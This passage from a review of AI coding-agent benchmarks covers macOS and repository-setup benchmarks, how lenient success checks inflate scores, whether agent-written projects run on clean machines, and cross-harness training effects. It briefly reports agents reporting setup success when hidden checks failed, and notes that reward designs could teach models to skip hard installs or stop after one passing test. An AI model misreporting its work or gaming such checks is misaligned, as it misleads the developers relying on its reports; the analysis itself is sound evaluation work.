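Benchmarks can still run on macOS. *MacAgentBench* (2026) puts a macOS virtual machine inside a Docker container that starts in 30 seconds. An earlier benchmark, macOSWorld, used dedicated Macs in Amazon's cloud and needed 15 minutes to restore one between tasks. *MacAgentBench* has 676 tasks in 25 applications, and nearly 60% involve both the graphical interface and the command line. The tasks test general use of a Mac rather than bug fixing in a code repository.

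*Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports results on this benchmark from 30 physical Mac minis. The model solved 69.2% of the tasks overall and 68.2% of the 44 in the development category. It worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, so the score is weak evidence of how a coding agent would handle the Mac's version of `sed`. There is also no Linux score for comparison.

*SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) has agents add features to a codebase of about 5 GB written in Swift and Objective-C, the main languages for Apple apps. This tests their knowledge of those languages more than their ability to use a Mac's shell or file system.

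## Benchmarks of repository setup

The agents in SWE-bench-Live and OS-Bench started with a project that already built and ran. In repository-setup benchmarks, the agent does this setup itself, usually in a Linux container with little installed. The best scores on these benchmarks for Python projects range from 7% to 92%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what counts as a working setup, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the criterion used.

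Setup failures can also hide how well an agent programs, because an agent that never gets the project running has no fair chance to show whether it could have done the task. *RepoLaunch* cites GitTaskBench, which gives agents unprepared repositories, as finding that agents failed to build a working environment in 65% of cases. This figure is second-hand, and its meaning depends on whether "cases" refers to all attempts or only failed ones. If agents failed half of their tasks, 65% of the failures would be about a third of all attempts.

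### From a fresh copy to a passing test

Most projects need the same steps, although an error at one step often sends the agent back to an earlier one.

1. Find the instructions. They may be in the README, in a manifest that lists the project's dependencies, or in its CI configuration. The planning agent in *RepoClean* (2026) reads manifests first, then CI files, then written documentation. CI files are useful because they contain commands that a machine actually runs. An agent in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) set up 44 repositories when it could use every source, 33 with only CI files and 15 with only text files. A common error here is "Could not open requirements file", because the README names a file that has since moved.

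2. Choose a language version. Python 3.12 removed a module that many older installation scripts import, so they can fail with "No module named 'distutils'". As with `tomllib` on the Windows laptop, this looks like a missing package but is really a version problem.

3. Install system packages. Pip doesn't install compilers or most C libraries. If PostgreSQL's development files are missing, building the driver `psycopg2` stops with "pg_config executable not found". On Ubuntu the missing program is in `libpq-dev`, a name the agent has to know or look up.

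4. Install language packages. Two packages may need incompatible versions of a third. Poetry, a Python dependency manager, then reports "version solving failed". Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SetupX*, describe a setup agent that met such a conflict and switched to pip. Pip ignored the project's locked versions, which caused further conflicts.

5. Build the project. "Python.h: No such file or directory" means that Python's development headers are missing, so the agent has to return to step 3. Large projects can also run out of time or memory. *RepoLaunch* allowed 30 minutes per command, and these limits accounted for 61.2% of its failed C and C++ builds.

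6. Find the test command. `npm test` stops with "Missing script" if the project calls its tests something else, and pytest can report "collected 0 items" in the wrong folder. In JavaScript and TypeScript projects, not working out how to run the tests was the most common reason for failure in *RepoLaunch*, at 33.2%.

7. Verify the result. Tests may need a program that no Python manifest lists. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *RAT*, give the example of Flask-MQTT, whose tests need a running message broker. Their agent found this in the CI configuration, while another agent, Repo2Run, kept changing the Python packages.

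In *RepoLaunch*, about a third of the projects that a single command such as `make` should build produced build or test errors. An agent therefore needs to read errors and try again. Without repeated attempts, the agent that had set up 44 repositories set up only 11.

### What each benchmark counts as success

*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) contains 329 Python repositories and 665 Java or Kotlin repositories. It excludes every project that a simple fixed script could set up, so the remaining ones are harder than average. A Python setup passes if a program that reads the code without running it can resolve every import, and a Java or Kotlin setup passes if the project compiles. The best agent used GPT-4o and succeeded on 6.69% of the Python repositories and 29.47% of the Java and Kotlin ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

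Eliseeva and colleagues also describe two earlier systems, each with its own small benchmark. Installamatic set up 21 of 40 repositories, where success required only one passing test. ExecutionAgent set up 33 of 50 projects in five languages, and its evaluation compared test results with the projects' CI logs.

*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Moghaddam, 2025) has 93 tasks, each with a fixed command that checks the result. The OpenHands agent succeeded on 38.9% to 57.4% of the repository tasks and 20.0% to 53.3% of the tasks that involved a local database.

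*Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EnConda-Bench, a benchmark designed to show where setup goes wrong. Language models added errors, such as a wrong file path or an unsupported Python version, to working READMEs. The agent has to identify each error, suggest a fix and write a script that sets up the project.

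*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contains 51 tasks based on published research software. The agent receives a paper, its code and a clean Linux virtual machine, and may not use Docker. A hidden program then runs a shortened version of an experiment from the paper. Some tasks need graphics drivers or a custom Linux kernel, which makes them harder than setting up a typical web project.

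| Benchmark | Year | Tasks | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installamatic | 2024 | 40 Python repositories | At least one test passes | 21 of 40 |
| EnvBench, by Eliseeva and colleagues | 2025 | 329 Python and 665 JVM repositories | No unresolved imports (Python); project compiles (JVM) | 6.69% and 29.47%, GPT-4o |
| SetupBench, by Arora and colleagues | 2025 | 93 | A fixed command succeeds | 57.4% on repository tasks, OpenHands |
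| Repo2Run | 2025 | 420 Python repositories | Python can import all test functions | 71.4% on 42 tasks under a stricter rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| EnConda-Bench, by Kuang and colleagues | 2025 | 4,201 altered READMEs | Project builds and its tests run correctly | 22.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 with Repo2Run |
| SetupX, by Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | 100 Python repositories | No confirmed setup fault | 92%, Qwen3.5-Plus |
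| DeployBench, by Wang and colleagues | 2026 | 51 | An experiment from the paper runs and gives the expected output | 51.0%, GPT-5.3-Codex |
| RATBench, by Huang and colleagues | 2026 | More than 2,500 repositories in five languages | Share of tests passed (Python); install or build command succeeds (most others) | 86.8% on Python, GPT-5.2 |

The scores in the last column don't rank the models, because the projects, harnesses and time limits all differ.

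### How a lenient check inflates the score

Repo2Run's original criterion could count a setup as successful even if the tests would fail as soon as they ran, perhaps because a database was missing, since Python could still import the test functions. *RepoLaunch* therefore rescored Repo2Run, counting a setup only if more than half of the project's tests passed. With GPT-5, Repo2Run succeeded on 25 of 42 Python tasks (59.5%). *RepoLaunch* doesn't give the result for the same 42 tasks under the original criterion, so it's unclear how much that criterion inflated the score.

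Zhou and colleagues measured the inflation directly. They ran several setup systems on 100 repositories from EnvBench's Python collection, using the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, for each system. After each run, one agent looked for setup faults by importing the main dependencies, trying documented commands and running the tests. A second agent then checked each reported fault by running its own commands.

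EnvBench's setup agent passed the import check on 90% of these repositories, but only 38% passed when the dependencies had to work inside the container. For the three specialized tools that Zhou and colleagues examined, success rates were 23 to 52 percentage points higher by the tool's own measure than by the independent check. That check could favour SetupX, because the same team designed both and SetupX runs a similar check while it works, but this doesn't explain why the other tools' own measures gave such higher success rates.

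A lenient check, such as whether a container starts, can also change which system looks better. Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026), in *EnvAgent*, had OpenAI's Codex write container recipes for 54 repositories, then checked the containers for required files, tools and working commands. (Their benchmark is also called EnvBench.) With GPT-4.1-mini, 28 containers built and started, compared with 21 for the larger GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1's running containers averaged about 67% of the weighted checks, compared with 43% for GPT-4.1-mini's, when each model's combined score is divided by the share of its containers that started.

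RATBench applies different standards to different languages. A JavaScript project passes if its packages install, while a Python project is scored by the share of its tests that pass. With DeepSeek-V3, Huang and colleagues' agent scored 98.7% on Rust, where the project only has to compile, and 63.2% on Python. Because the standards differ, this gap doesn't show that Rust projects are easier to set up.

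The Python scores depend on what the repository contains. The agent scored 50.5% on repositories with tests and a working container recipe, 69.5% on those with tests but no recipe, and 92.0% on those with neither. Huang and colleagues interpret the last figure as evidence that the agent can cope with little information. However, projects without tests are judged by simple checks that an evaluator has to find or write, and these may be easier to pass. The first two scores also differ in which tests they include. The 50.5% is based on every existing test, while the 69.5% excludes tests that fail because of faults in the code.

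Even a strict rule can overstate success if it counts only the tests that load. Suppose a project has 200 tests, but a missing package prevents pytest from loading 150 of them. If 45 of the remaining 50 pass, the setup appears to score 90%, although only 22.5% of the full set passed. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) avoids this by establishing the expected number of tests for each of its 200 repositories in advance.

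EnvBench's import check can be too strict as well as too lenient. A project may import a package for an optional feature that most users never install. Without that package, the project can still work but fail the check, so some of GPT-4o's failures in 2025 may have been usable setups.

### Agents that stop too soon

On a real project, the agent has to choose its own way to check that setup is complete, because there is no hidden program to check it. The five models in *DeployBench* failed 181 of 255 runs. In 102 of those failures, the agent chose to stop, and in 60 of those 102, it had written that the setup succeeded.

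One task involved AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the project's library, tested it on a toy model and reported success. The hidden check ran the paper's training script, which immediately failed because the `huggingface_hub` package was missing. The agent's test covered too little of the project to reveal the missing package.

Training in prepared containers could encourage this mistake, because an agent there rarely has to decide whether the machine is ready. Differences in ability could also explain it. In the same harness, GPT-5.4-Mini chose to stop in 42 of its 47 failures, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 5 of its 27.

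Wang and colleagues also examined what agents did after a command failed. In successful runs, agents read logs or files or changed the command 52.9% of the time, compared with 36.3% in failed runs. In failed runs, they also spent less time inspecting the environment and more time repeating installations. This is some of the more direct evidence that probing is associated with success, but it doesn't show that probing causes success. A hard installation produces more failed attempts whatever the agent does, so the agent has more opportunities to repeat them.

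An agent can diagnose an error and still fail to produce a working setup. In EnConda-Bench, the best-performing combination, Repo2Run with Claude Sonnet 4, described 52.2% of errors correctly, suggested a correct fix for 47.3%, and completed the setup in 22.9% of tasks. Kuang and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to act on feedback.

Some of that gap is probably arithmetic. The altered READMEs contain an average of 2.25 errors each, and one unfixed error can stop the whole setup. If the agent fixes each error independently with probability 0.473, the probability that it fixes both errors in a README with two is

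0.473² ≈ 0.22.

That is close to the observed success rate, so the agent may carry out most of the fixes it suggests and still fail because it misses another error.

### What a better harness and a prepared image add

*RepoLaunch* compared its own setup agent with SWE-agent on 152 tasks in eight languages. The projects came from existing benchmarks, with up to three versions of each project chosen as far apart in time as possible. "Built" in the table means the project's tests could run. The stricter columns also require the agent to produce working test commands and recover the tests that a known bug fix should repair. All percentages are shares of the 152 tasks.

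| Model | SWE-agent: built | RepoLaunch: built | SWE-agent: known tests recovered | RepoLaunch: known tests recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 78.9% | 31.6% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.6% | 84.9% | 49.3% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.6% | 90.8% | 52.6% | 83.6% |

With GPT-5, RepoLaunch's build success rate was 16 percentage points higher than SWE-agent's. Switching SWE-agent from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 5 raised its rate by 19 points. The better harness and the better model therefore helped by similar amounts, and using both helped most. RepoLaunch has web search, written guidance for each language and a separate agent that verifies the build, and the comparison doesn't show which of these produced the gain. The projects are well known and had all been set up successfully before, so they are easier than a random selection from GitHub.

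The researchers then tested RepoLaunch with GPT-5, removing one part at a time, on the same 152 tasks for Linux and 200 others for Windows. In one version of the test, the agent started from a bare Ubuntu or Windows Server image instead of the usual image, which already contains the main tools for the project's language.

| Starting image | Linux: built | Linux: average steps | Windows: built | Windows: average steps |
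|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared for the language | 78.9% | 25.0 | 60.5% | 41.2 |
| Bare system | 67.1% | 31.1 | 46.0% | 58.6 |

*RepoLaunch* states at one point that prepared images save steps without affecting success, but these results contradict that. Without them, success falls by about 12 points on Linux and 14.5 on Windows. Allowing for chance, the drop could be from 2 to 22 points on Linux and from 5 to 24 on Windows, so there is no clear evidence that Windows agents depend more on a prepared image. Huang and colleagues found a larger effect on Python projects, where removing their system for choosing an image cut the score from 63.2% to 40.5%.

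A bare image makes the task harder because there is more to install and more can go wrong. The extra installation also uses some of the agent's limited steps, 60 on Linux and 90 on Windows during the main setup stage. The lower scores are therefore not evidence of a learned habit. On Windows, removing the written guidance while keeping the prepared image reduced success by 8 points, to 52.5%. This suggests that missing information matters too, although a drop of that size on 200 tasks could be chance.

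Comparing agents with people would help show how much of the remaining failure comes from the difficulty of the task. Huang and colleagues asked senior engineers to set up three Python repositories. The engineers got 89.4% of the tests to pass in an average of 13.7 minutes, while the agent RAT reached 91.5% in 31.3 minutes. On these projects, the agent's main disadvantage was speed. Three repositories are too few to tell whether this is typical, and the engineers also started by choosing a suitable container image, which people don't usually do on a laptop.

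### Can agents learn setup?

Setup is well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check the result. *Advancing Environment Setup LLMs through Online Reinforcement Learning* trains models this way. The choice of reward matters because a model rewarded for installing packages without an error could learn to skip packages that are hard to install, and one rewarded for a single passing test could learn to stop once that test passes.

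*DockSmith* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on records of agents building Docker environments. The model became much more reliable at building them and achieved the best result for an open model of its size on Multi-Docker-Eval, which tests the same skill. Combining these records with other training also improved performance on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench, and the model recovered from errors more consistently.

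This is good evidence that training can improve setup, and it suggests that some of the improvement carries over to other work. An agent that has practised diagnosing failed installations may well be better at diagnosing failed tests. But training on any large collection of agent records might help with these benchmarks. Isolating the effect of setup practice would require a comparison with a model trained on the same amount of ordinary bug-fixing records. The other benchmarks also run mainly in Linux containers, so the gains don't show that the skill carries over to PowerShell or a Mac.

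Agents can also get better at setup without any change to the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues gave SetupX a database of fixes from earlier projects, each stored with the error messages it applies to. One fix is to resolve a Poetry conflict within Poetry instead of switching to pip. The database raised success from 82% to 92%. It contained no fixes from the 100 test repositories, so SetupX could not look up the answers.

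That gain suggests that agents fail partly because they lack knowledge about common faults, which a harness can supply. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 left the score at 92%. A stronger model did help Huang and colleagues' agent, which scored 47.2% on Python with Qwen3-Coder-30B and 86.8% with GPT-5.2. Perhaps the SetupX database already contained most of what a stronger model would have added, or the eight remaining projects had problems that neither the database nor a stronger model could fix.

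### From a clean container to a workstation

SetupX can save a copy of the container before trying a fix and restore it if the fix fails. This helps because a failed installation may have changed the versions of several packages, and uninstalling one doesn't restore the others. A developer's laptop usually can't be restored this way, so an agent that has learned to experiment freely in a container could leave the laptop in a worse state, even if it eventually gets the new project running.

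A setup can also work for the agent but fail for the developer. Arora and colleagues found that agents made changes that didn't last beyond their session. If an agent installs a tool and adds its folder to `PATH` with `export`, later commands in that shell can find the tool, but a developer who opens a new terminal gets "command not found". A benchmark that checks only the agent's shell would count this setup as a success.

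The benchmarks exclude other common difficulties. Eliseeva and colleagues left out repositories with several separately configured projects or any Docker files. RATBench uses a single container and doesn't handle setups that need special hardware or a person's credentials. These limits make automatic testing practical, but many company projects need a private package registry, several services or an access key.

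*RepoLaunch* also tested its agent on projects for Android and embedded devices, and the agent set up 23 of 25 and 22 of 25, respectively. It worked in Linux-based containers for all of them, so the results show that it can install unfamiliar development tools on Linux, but not that it can handle unfamiliar systems.

Its Windows results are more relevant here, and the agent's failures there differed somewhat from those on Linux. Failure to install dependencies caused 20.2% of the failed Windows builds, compared with 3.3% to 19.8% across the six Linux language groups. However, each Windows run started in a clean server container rather than on a laptop already in use.

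Container scores probably predict part of an agent's performance on a workstation, since the agent needs to read manifests and understand package errors on both, but they are a poor guide to its actual success rate there. A laptop may already have the right compiler, which makes setup easier than in a bare container, or it may have an old Python that takes precedence over the right one. Running the 100 SetupX repositories on several ordinary laptops as well as in containers would show whether the same agents still score highest and how far their scores fall.

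## Whether agent-written projects run on a clean machine

In the setup benchmarks, agents installed projects that other people had written. When an agent writes the project, somebody else has to install it, and the code may depend on things that only the agent's machine had. In the clean-machine test, a tester looks for such dependencies by copying the project to a machine with an operating system and the language's own tools, installing only what the project declares, and running it.

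### From a declared dependency to a failure

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a Python program that reads QR codes from images. The agent uses the packages pyzbar and Pillow and lists both, with exact versions, in `requirements.txt`, the project's manifest. The program works on the developer's Windows laptop. A colleague then tries it on a clean Ubuntu machine.

1. `python3 -m pip install -r requirements.txt` succeeds, and pip installs both packages.
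2. `python3 read_qr.py ticket.png` stops with "Unable to find zbar shared library".
3. Reinstalling pyzbar changes nothing. The package is a thin layer of Python over zbar, a library written in C. On Windows pyzbar comes with its own copy of zbar, but on Linux it expects the operating system to have one.
4. `apt-get install libzbar0` adds the library, and the program runs.

The agent declared every Python package correctly. It couldn't list zbar in `requirements.txt`, which is only for Python packages, but it could have added the `apt-get` command to a setup script or the README, or chosen a package that includes its own C code.

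A missing system library is one of four common errors that can go unnoticed on the machine where the agent wrote the code.

| Error | Why the code works at first | Typical message on a clean machine |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared package | Somebody installed the package earlier | "No module named 'bcrypt'" |
| Missing system library | The operating system already has it | "Could NOT find OpenSSL" |
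| Unpinned version | The machine has an older version that still works | "module 'gym.wrappers' has no attribute 'Monitor'" |
| Hardcoded absolute path | The folder exists on that machine | "No such file or directory: '/home/anna/data/input.csv'" |

### Three agents in four languages

Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist the same 50 tasks in each of Python, JavaScript, Java and C++, for a total of 600 projects. The tasks covered data processing, cryptography, image processing, networking, text processing, compression, mathematics and system utilities. None needed an outside service or a password.

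Each language had its own Ubuntu 22.04 container with little more than the language's tools and package manager. It lacked common development libraries, such as OpenSSL for encryption and libcurl for downloads. The agents worked outside these containers, but in the prompt the researchers described a clean Ubuntu 22.04 machine with only the language's runtime installed. They also asked for a manifest listing every dependency, including indirect ones, with exact versions. The researchers copied each project into its container by hand, ran it, and pasted any error back into the conversation, up to ten times.

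The table shows the share of projects that ran on the first attempt, followed by the share that ran after repairs.

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86% → 100% | 96% → 100% | 18% → 100% | 36% → 100% |
| Codex | 88% → 100% | 88% → 100% | 44–88% → 100% | 44% → 94% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 32% → 100% | 84% → 100% | about 50% → 96% | 80% → 98% |

Gemini's first-attempt Java score can be calculated from its final score and the share of failures it repaired. Codex's first-attempt Java score is somewhere between its C++ and Python scores. No agent did well in every language on the first attempt, but most repairs took only one to three rounds. The kind of task mattered less than the language, and no domain was hard for all three agents.

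Vangala and Malik also sorted the C++ failures by cause. Among projects that failed at first, a missing system library stopped 28 of Claude's 32, 5 of Codex's 28 and none of Gemini's 10. That is 33 of 70, or 47%, although the researchers write that such libraries account for the majority of C++ build failures.

Claude's result is fairly good evidence of a learned habit. The prompt had described the machine, so Claude had the relevant information. It repaired all 28 projects once it saw the errors, so the tasks weren't too hard for it. The other two agents made this mistake much less often on the same tasks.

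The test may be unfair to C++ projects because C++ has no standard manifest for system libraries. Human programmers often write a build script that checks for OpenSSL and tell users in the README to install it first. The researchers define the test as running the code with its manifest and don't mention following the README, so some of Claude's projects might have worked for a person who followed the instructions.

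The researchers attribute these assumptions to the models' training data. If they are right, the assumptions could come from ordinary public code rather than training containers. Many published C++ projects rely on OpenSSL already being installed, and a model could learn to do the same from their code without running a command. Agent training may do little to correct this. The bug-fixing containers described earlier already include each project's dependencies, so code that relies on an undeclared dependency can still receive the full reward.

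Claude also used outside packages where it didn't need them. On tasks the researchers judged solvable with the language's standard library alone, it declared at least one external package 91.8% of the time, averaged over the four languages, and every time in C++. Each extra package can be missing from a clean machine. C++ projects with longer dependency lists succeeded less often on the first attempt (a rank correlation of −0.41), although harder tasks could explain both the longer lists and the failures.

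### An earlier study with different results

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) had run a similar test on 300 projects that the same three companies' agents wrote from 100 prompts. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without changes.

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Codex | 87.5% | 54.3% | 24.0% |
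| Gemini | 100% | 71.4% | 28.0% |

The two studies have conflicting results on which agent is good at which language. Claude scored 80% on Java in the first study and 18% in the second, while Gemini scored 100% on Python in the first and 32% in the second. The tasks and model versions differed, so neither table is a reliable guide to choosing an agent.

The prompts also differed, in that only the later one explicitly asked for exact versions of indirect dependencies. An agent that writes dozens of version numbers from memory is more likely to name one that doesn't exist or that conflicts with another. This could explain part of Gemini's low Python score, but Vangala and Malik don't break down the Python failures by cause.

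The earlier study gives causes for all 95 of its failures. Bugs in the code caused 50, and another 16 projects were too malformed to process. Undeclared packages caused 10, conflicts with the system 4, and other problems the remaining 15. Some of the bugs were wrong assumptions about where files were, but others, such as syntax errors, would stop a program on any machine. A failed clean-machine test is therefore weak evidence of a wrong assumption about the environment unless the same project also ran where the agent wrote it.

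Undeclared packages stopped only about 3% of the 300 projects. In the same study, projects declaring three packages load an average of 37 when they run, but package managers install most of the others automatically, so those don't need to be declared. If a manifest names only pandas, a Python package for data analysis, pip also installs numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata and six.

The later study's measure of "hidden" dependencies has the same limitation. The researchers recorded which files each working program opened, and from this worked out which packages it had loaded. If *D* is the set of packages the agent declared and *L* the set the program loaded, then

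hidden rate = |*L* \ *D*| / |*L*|, and unused rate = |*D* \ *L*| / |*D*|.

In JavaScript, the hidden rate was about 62% and the unused rate about 49%. These figures cover only projects that ran in the end, so the hidden packages must have been available. In Python, the most common hidden packages were six, python-dateutil and pytz, all of which pip installs along with pandas. A high hidden rate mostly means that agents didn't list indirect dependencies, even though the prompt had asked them to. That matters for a security review based on the manifest, but it doesn't stop the program from running.

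A single successful test is also weak evidence about the agent's next attempt. Vangala and Malik had Claude write every project three times in separate conversations, and it never declared the same set of packages all three times. On average, two of its lists for the same task had 7% to 14% of their combined packages in common.

### Fresh copies in E2E-SWE and ICAE-Bench

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) includes a related check in its benchmark of 186 tasks in 11 programming languages. The agent receives a written specification and an empty folder, and must produce a whole project and a script, `setup.sh`, that installs it. The grader copies the project into a fresh container, runs `setup.sh`, and then runs hidden tests, all of which must pass.

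Running a fresh copy of the project on a clean machine catches anything the agent did by hand and didn't record. For example, an agent might run a command that generates part of the code, see its own tests pass, and leave the command out of `setup.sh`. If the generated files aren't in the project folder, the fresh copy fails.

E2E-SWE doesn't catch undeclared packages, because the fresh container already includes every required dependency. The container also has no network connection, so `setup.sh` couldn't download anything. E2E-SWE therefore tests whether a project still runs when moved to an identical machine, which is easier than running on a clean one.

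Ding and colleagues don't report how many projects failed because of this rule. The best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 67.7% of the tasks, so the rule caused at most 32.3% of its attempts to fail, and probably far fewer, since ordinary bugs also cause failures. Running the hidden tests in the agent's original container as well would give the exact number.

*ICAE-Bench* also grades projects in a fresh container, and it counts those that produced no output because of a build or run-time error. The count was 25 of 480 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 127 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 209 for MiniMax-M2.5. These counts include code that would not have run on any machine, so they too are only upper limits on failures from missing dependencies. For the two strongest models, that limit is about 5%.

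The benchmark also includes an experiment on how preinstalled packages affect an agent's work. On 50 of the smaller tasks, the model GLM-5.1 passed 37.4% of test cases when it started with a basic language image, and 28.4% when the image also held the original project's dependencies. Its code was nearly seven times as long as the original projects' code with the fuller image, and about half as long with the basic one. The researchers suggest that the basic image encourages simpler, more self-contained programs. If so, the model adapts to the machine when it can inspect it, although the experiment covered only one model and 50 tasks.

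### Loose versions and absolute paths

A clean-machine test run straight after the agent finishes will usually miss an unpinned version, because the newest version of each package is still the one the agent expected. *Less is More?* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the failure appearing later. The manifest for PFRL, a machine-learning library, allowed any version of the package gym newer than 0.9.7, so in July 2023 pip installed version 0.26.2. But gym had removed its `Monitor` component in version 0.23.0, and PFRL's code stopped with an error when it tried to use `Monitor`. PFRL's developers could not have known about the removal when they wrote the manifest, because version 0.23.0 did not exist yet.

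Agents often specify a version when they add a dependency to an existing project. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests added a dependency, and that 75.0% of the 2,128 new dependencies came with a version. The share was 100% in TypeScript and Go, 82.5% in Python and 46.9% in C#. But these figures include open-ended requirements such as `>=1.0`, the kind that broke PFRL. The C# figure may be too low, because a C# project can keep its version numbers in a separate file.

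There is less evidence on absolute paths. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) found 31 cases of wrong paths or file references in AI-written code, compared with 87 syntax and type errors. It doesn't separate absolute paths from other path mistakes, such as a misspelled folder name.

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a clearer case. A model was asked to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, store its data in the standard place. It hardcoded system-specific directories, while the human fix called a library that finds the right folder on each operating system. Tests that run only on Linux might accept either version. Similarly, testing in a fresh container won't expose a hardcoded absolute path if the grader puts the project in the same folder as before.

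### Whether people do better

Neither clean-machine study includes projects written by people, who also leave out dependencies. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study of R files in Harvard's public data archive, where only 25% of the files ran on the first try. That is well below the agents' 68.3%, but published research code may be years old when it is tested, and the packages it uses may have changed since it was written.

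The largest sample of human-written code comes from Peng and colleagues, who installed 338,069 releases of popular Python packages in empty containers. About 90% installed correctly, but 142,521 releases (42%) contained an import that the declared dependencies didn't supply. As with EnvBench's import check, some of these imports may be for optional features, and the researchers don't class the problem as fatal.

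*Dependency Smells in JavaScript Projects* (2020) examined 1,146 actively maintained projects. It found that 63.6% used at least one package they hadn't declared as a runtime dependency, and 79.8% declared at least one they didn't use. The 2025 study of agents lists undeclared packages in only 13 of its 300 projects (about 4%), although its text elsewhere gives the share as 13%.

These figures don't show that agents are more careful than people. The JavaScript projects had a median of 21 authors and 15 dependencies, while the agents' projects were new and typically declared about three dependencies. An undeclared package can go unnoticed in more places in a large project. The agents' prompts also asked for complete manifests. A fair comparison would give programmers the same tasks, prompt and containers as the agents.

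People hardcode paths too. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists published research code that refers to folders such as `C:/Users/` and `D:/Dropbox/`, which exist only on the researcher's computer. Models learn to program partly from public code, so they may have learned some of these mistakes from people.

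## Experiments that change the harness

A model's bad assumptions may come from careless public code or from agent training. Researchers can test for the effect of training by changing only the harness and keeping the model, task and container the same. The tool names, call format, output layout and rules for each turn then differ from those the model practised with.

Changing the harness is a cleaner test than moving an agent from Linux to Windows, which also changes the programming work. The bug, the code and the tests stay the same, so a large drop in performance can't come from a harder bug. The harness normally describes its tools in the prompt, so the model isn't missing that information. The main remaining explanations are the model's learned habits and the quality of the harness.

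### One edit in two formats

Suppose an agent needs to change a timeout in `settings.py` from 3 seconds to 30. The open-source harness OpenHands gives the model an editing tool. In simplified form, the call is:

```
str_replace_editor
{"command": "str_replace",
 "path": "/testbed/settings.py",
 "old_str": "timeout = 3\n",
 "new_str": "timeout = 30\n"}
```

The harness mini-swe-agent, which is only about 100 lines long, has no editing tool. The model writes a Bash command:

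```
sed -i 's/^timeout = 3$/timeout = 30/' /testbed/settings.py
```

The two harnesses also respond differently.

| | OpenHands editing tool and shell | mini-swe-agent with `sed` |
|---|---|---|
| The edit succeeds | Prints the changed lines | Prints no text |
| The old text isn't in the file | Returns an error | Prints no text and reports success |
| An earlier command changed folder | The change persists | The next command starts in the original folder |
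| The agent has finished | Calls a `finish` tool | Prints an agreed marker |

A model trained with OpenHands might call `str_replace_editor` in mini-swe-agent, where no such tool exists. It might also run `cd src` in one step and `pytest` in the next. Both commands are valid, but `pytest` won't run in `src` because the directory change doesn't carry over between steps.

### Orchard's cross-harness matrix

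*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such differences matter. The researchers made two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking by supervised fine-tuning, using the same training recipe for both. Each version learned from about 12,000 transcripts in which a larger model, MiniMax-M2.5, had successfully fixed bugs. One version's transcripts came from OpenHands and the other's from mini-swe-agent. The researchers then ran each version in both harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks.

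| Harness used in training | Resolve rate in mini-swe-agent | Resolve rate in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

Both versions in each column used the same harness, so differences in harness quality don't affect the comparison between their scores. Training on the other harness's transcripts lowered the score by 29.9 points in mini-swe-agent and 34.5 points in OpenHands, an average of 32.2. Scores in mini-swe-agent averaged only 6.7 points higher than those in OpenHands. With 500 tasks per score, chance could account for about six points of either gap.

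Before any of this training, the model scored 22.0% in OpenHands, so fine-tuning on mini-swe-agent transcripts brought no improvement there. Yet the fine-tuned model solved 57.9% of the same tasks in mini-swe-agent. It could evidently fix many of these bugs but couldn't do so through OpenHands, which is strong evidence of a learned habit.

Training on both harnesses largely removed the gap. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on their full set of 107,185 transcripts, of which only 12,213 came from OpenHands. The resulting model scored 64.3% in mini-swe-agent and 62.1% in OpenHands. The OpenHands transcripts appear to be the same ones used for the matrix. If so, adding about 95,000 mini-swe-agent transcripts raised the OpenHands score from 53.5% to 62.1%. Training in one harness can apparently improve performance in another, provided the model has also learned the second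 harness's format.

But the full set was much larger and included transcripts from a second teacher model and useful parts of failed attempts. A fairer test of mixing would use 6,000 transcripts from each harness, keeping the total at 12,000.

The mixed model also did better in Moonshot AI's Kimi-CLI, a harness it hadn't seen, but its score fell to 45.0%. Training on two harnesses let it work well in both, but its performance still depended on the harness.

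### Unreadable calls and poorer problem-solving

A low score in an unfamiliar harness can mean that the harness couldn't read the model's calls, or that the calls worked and the model solved fewer problems. If *v* is the share of attempts with readable calls, and *s* is the success rate among those attempts, then

resolve rate = *v* × *s*.

If the version trained on mini-swe-agent kept its usual 57.9% success rate whenever OpenHands could read its calls, *v* would have to be 19.0/57.9, or about 33%, to give the 19.0% result. The matrix doesn't show whether two-thirds of the attempts were unreadable or the model did worse even when its calls could be read. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to call format, output structure and turn conventions together.

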